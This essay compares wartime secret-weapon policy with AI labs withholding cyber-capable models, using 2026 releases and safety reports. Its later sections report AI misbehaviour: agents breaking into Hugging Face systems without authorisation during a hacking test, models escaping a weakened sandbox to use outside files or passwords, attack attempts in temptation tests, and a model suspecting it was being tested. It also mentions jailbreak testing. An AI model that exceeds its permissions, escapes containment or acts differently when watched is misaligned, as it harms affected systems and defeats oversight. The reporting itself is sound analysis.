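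1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real chance should be lower, because similar tricks tend to fail together and OpenAI also uses separate programs to look for misuse. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that removes all its safeguards. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

An attacker who compares a program before and after a repair can often work out what the flaw was. Anthropic therefore gave details only of flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the description of the flaw. When the description is published, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the description by April. Anthropic thus advertised what Mythos could do without giving attackers the details, as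 Holmes recommends for secret weapons.

### Defenders without the tool

Fighter Command wanted chaff kept secret until Britain had a defence against it. Anthropic also wanted time for a defence, but it gave the dangerous model to the people working on that defence. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

People outside the programme can also benefit, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. The Navy's early use of the fuze, by contrast, did nothing for infantrymen in Italy. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. If maintainers could repair 2,000 a month, clearing that backlog would take five months, and having more users search for flaws would mainly add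 to it.

This is only a partial answer for those left out. Mythos can write repairs as well as find flaws, and a hospital with its own private software cannot count on Microsoft to check it. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 or so organisations with access in June were at most about one in a thousand of them. Nationality could also matter. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, lost its access after the American order, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept theirs. Gizmodo describes a fear among ordinary customers that people without the best models would become a permanent underclass.

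Neowin reports that OpenAI offered a cyber version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a select few. By November, OpenAI had tightened its limits in response to its own tests on recently disclosed browser flaws. In those tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI admits that the tighter limits obstruct some legitimate research and make the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted cyber work.

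Anthropic relaxed its restrictions over the same period. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60 per cent fewer blocked cyber requests in Fable 5.2 than in the previous version. Business customers could also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November the company extended Mythos to security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

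The wartime rules for when to use a new weapon depended partly on how long the enemy would take to copy it, but a criminal who can buy access to an AI model doesn't need to copy it. Unrestricted release is therefore right only if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do (g > h). A delay can improve that balance, because each flaw that defenders repair in the meantime leaves attackers with less to exploit. The delay stops being useful when repairs slow down or attackers get an equally good tool elsewhere.

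### Use inside the company only

A company can go further and let only its own staff use a model. Rivals then have no answers to train on, so the company can use the model every day with little risk of it being copied, as the Navy could with the proximity fuze over deep water.

The gain could be large. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster. In a genomics project, the model worked largely on its own for more than a week and trained a machine-learning model that did better than one recently published in *Science*. AI researchers also design and train models.

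A tenfold gain in part of a project is much less than a tenfold gain overall. If a model makes a fraction f of the work k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

When half the work goes ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Six months at that rate would still produce almost eleven months of research at the old pace, and a rival without a similar tool would fall five months further behind.

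In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that holding models back for internal use carries risks. It warned that a model doing a company's research could help build successors that nobody controls, and that a company could gain great power before the public or the government noticed. It recommended that companies' safety rules cover internal use and that companies share information about it with governments.

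Apollo was writing mainly about what might happen, but an incident in July 2026 supports part of its case. It showed that keeping a model inside the company to hide it from rivals does not necessarily confine it. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, without any customer asking them to. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better, and it now treats unauthorised action as a danger during development as well as after release.

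Both companies have since taken precautions over models that could speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before expanding its use among staff, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and built a central system that can stop its tasks. Anthropic limited how much Mythos 5.2 improved at some AI research skills during training. This limit gives up part of the advantage of using the model internally, unless Anthropic keeps a separate version without it.

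### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Another argument for withholding a model is that it preserves the developer's lead, which gives the developer time to make the model safe before a less careful rival catches up. For example, if the developer is four months ahead and withholding the model slows rivals by another month, the developer has up to five months for safety work.

A company that delays a release uses its lead for safety only if it moves staff and computing from capability to safeguards, or stops training while it repairs the safeguards. Otherwise it may keep training the next model during the delay and end up further ahead. OpenAI stopped some training during the two-week pause, and it also delayed a large training run for Astra's successors until 28 August.

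AI developers' leads over their rivals have been short. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI said that Astra had reached its highest cyber danger level on 1 September, about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The companies use different tests, so the two models may not be equal, and Anthropic's prediction was about many companies, not one. Even so, a safety plan that needed an undisputed lead of a year would already have failed.

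The companies spent part of the time on safety. In tests with hidden temptations to attack security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Anthropic spent the months after April improving Fable's safeguards, although it also made the model far cheaper and better at ordinary work. The companies reported these results themselves, and neither company's announcement gives the share of staff or computing that went into safeguards.

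The argument also holds only if rivals depend on copying. If they are developing the same thing independently, x is close to zero, and the developer has only the lead it started with. The students who matched GPT-2 did not need its full weights, and there is no sign that OpenAI needed Mythos to build Astra. Withholding a model for safety therefore makes most sense when the company has a specific fault it can fix in weeks or a few months. Open-ended research is a weaker reason, because rivals may catch up before it produces anything useful.

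### Where the wartime comparison fails

Britain and Germany could each hold back foil because only two air forces had to show restraint. Restraint among many companies lasts only until one of them gives it up. If each of five has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all five do is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The two cases also differ in who bears the losses. The British government was responsible for both the bomber crews that chaff might save and the cities the Germans might bomb if they copied it. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer, while the developer keeps the money from its sales.

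Those sales give companies a reason for release that the Chiefs of Staff never had. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. According to Bloomberg, GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But restricted use can be profitable too. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, after the free credits ran out, at two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. A reputation for danger may attract buyers, which is a good reason for outsiders to test a company's claims about its own model.

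The Allies could justify keeping the proximity fuze off the battlefield until Germany no longer had time to copy it. Competition in AI has no agreed end, so a company needs some other condition for release, such as a safeguard passing an outside test or a certain share of known flaws being repaired. Without one, a temporary restriction could become permanent, or end only because a competitor has released something similar.

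The greatest difference is that a model may act against its own user, whereas a fuze could only malfunction, for example by bursting too early. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to its trusted partners in June. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that it was taking a test.
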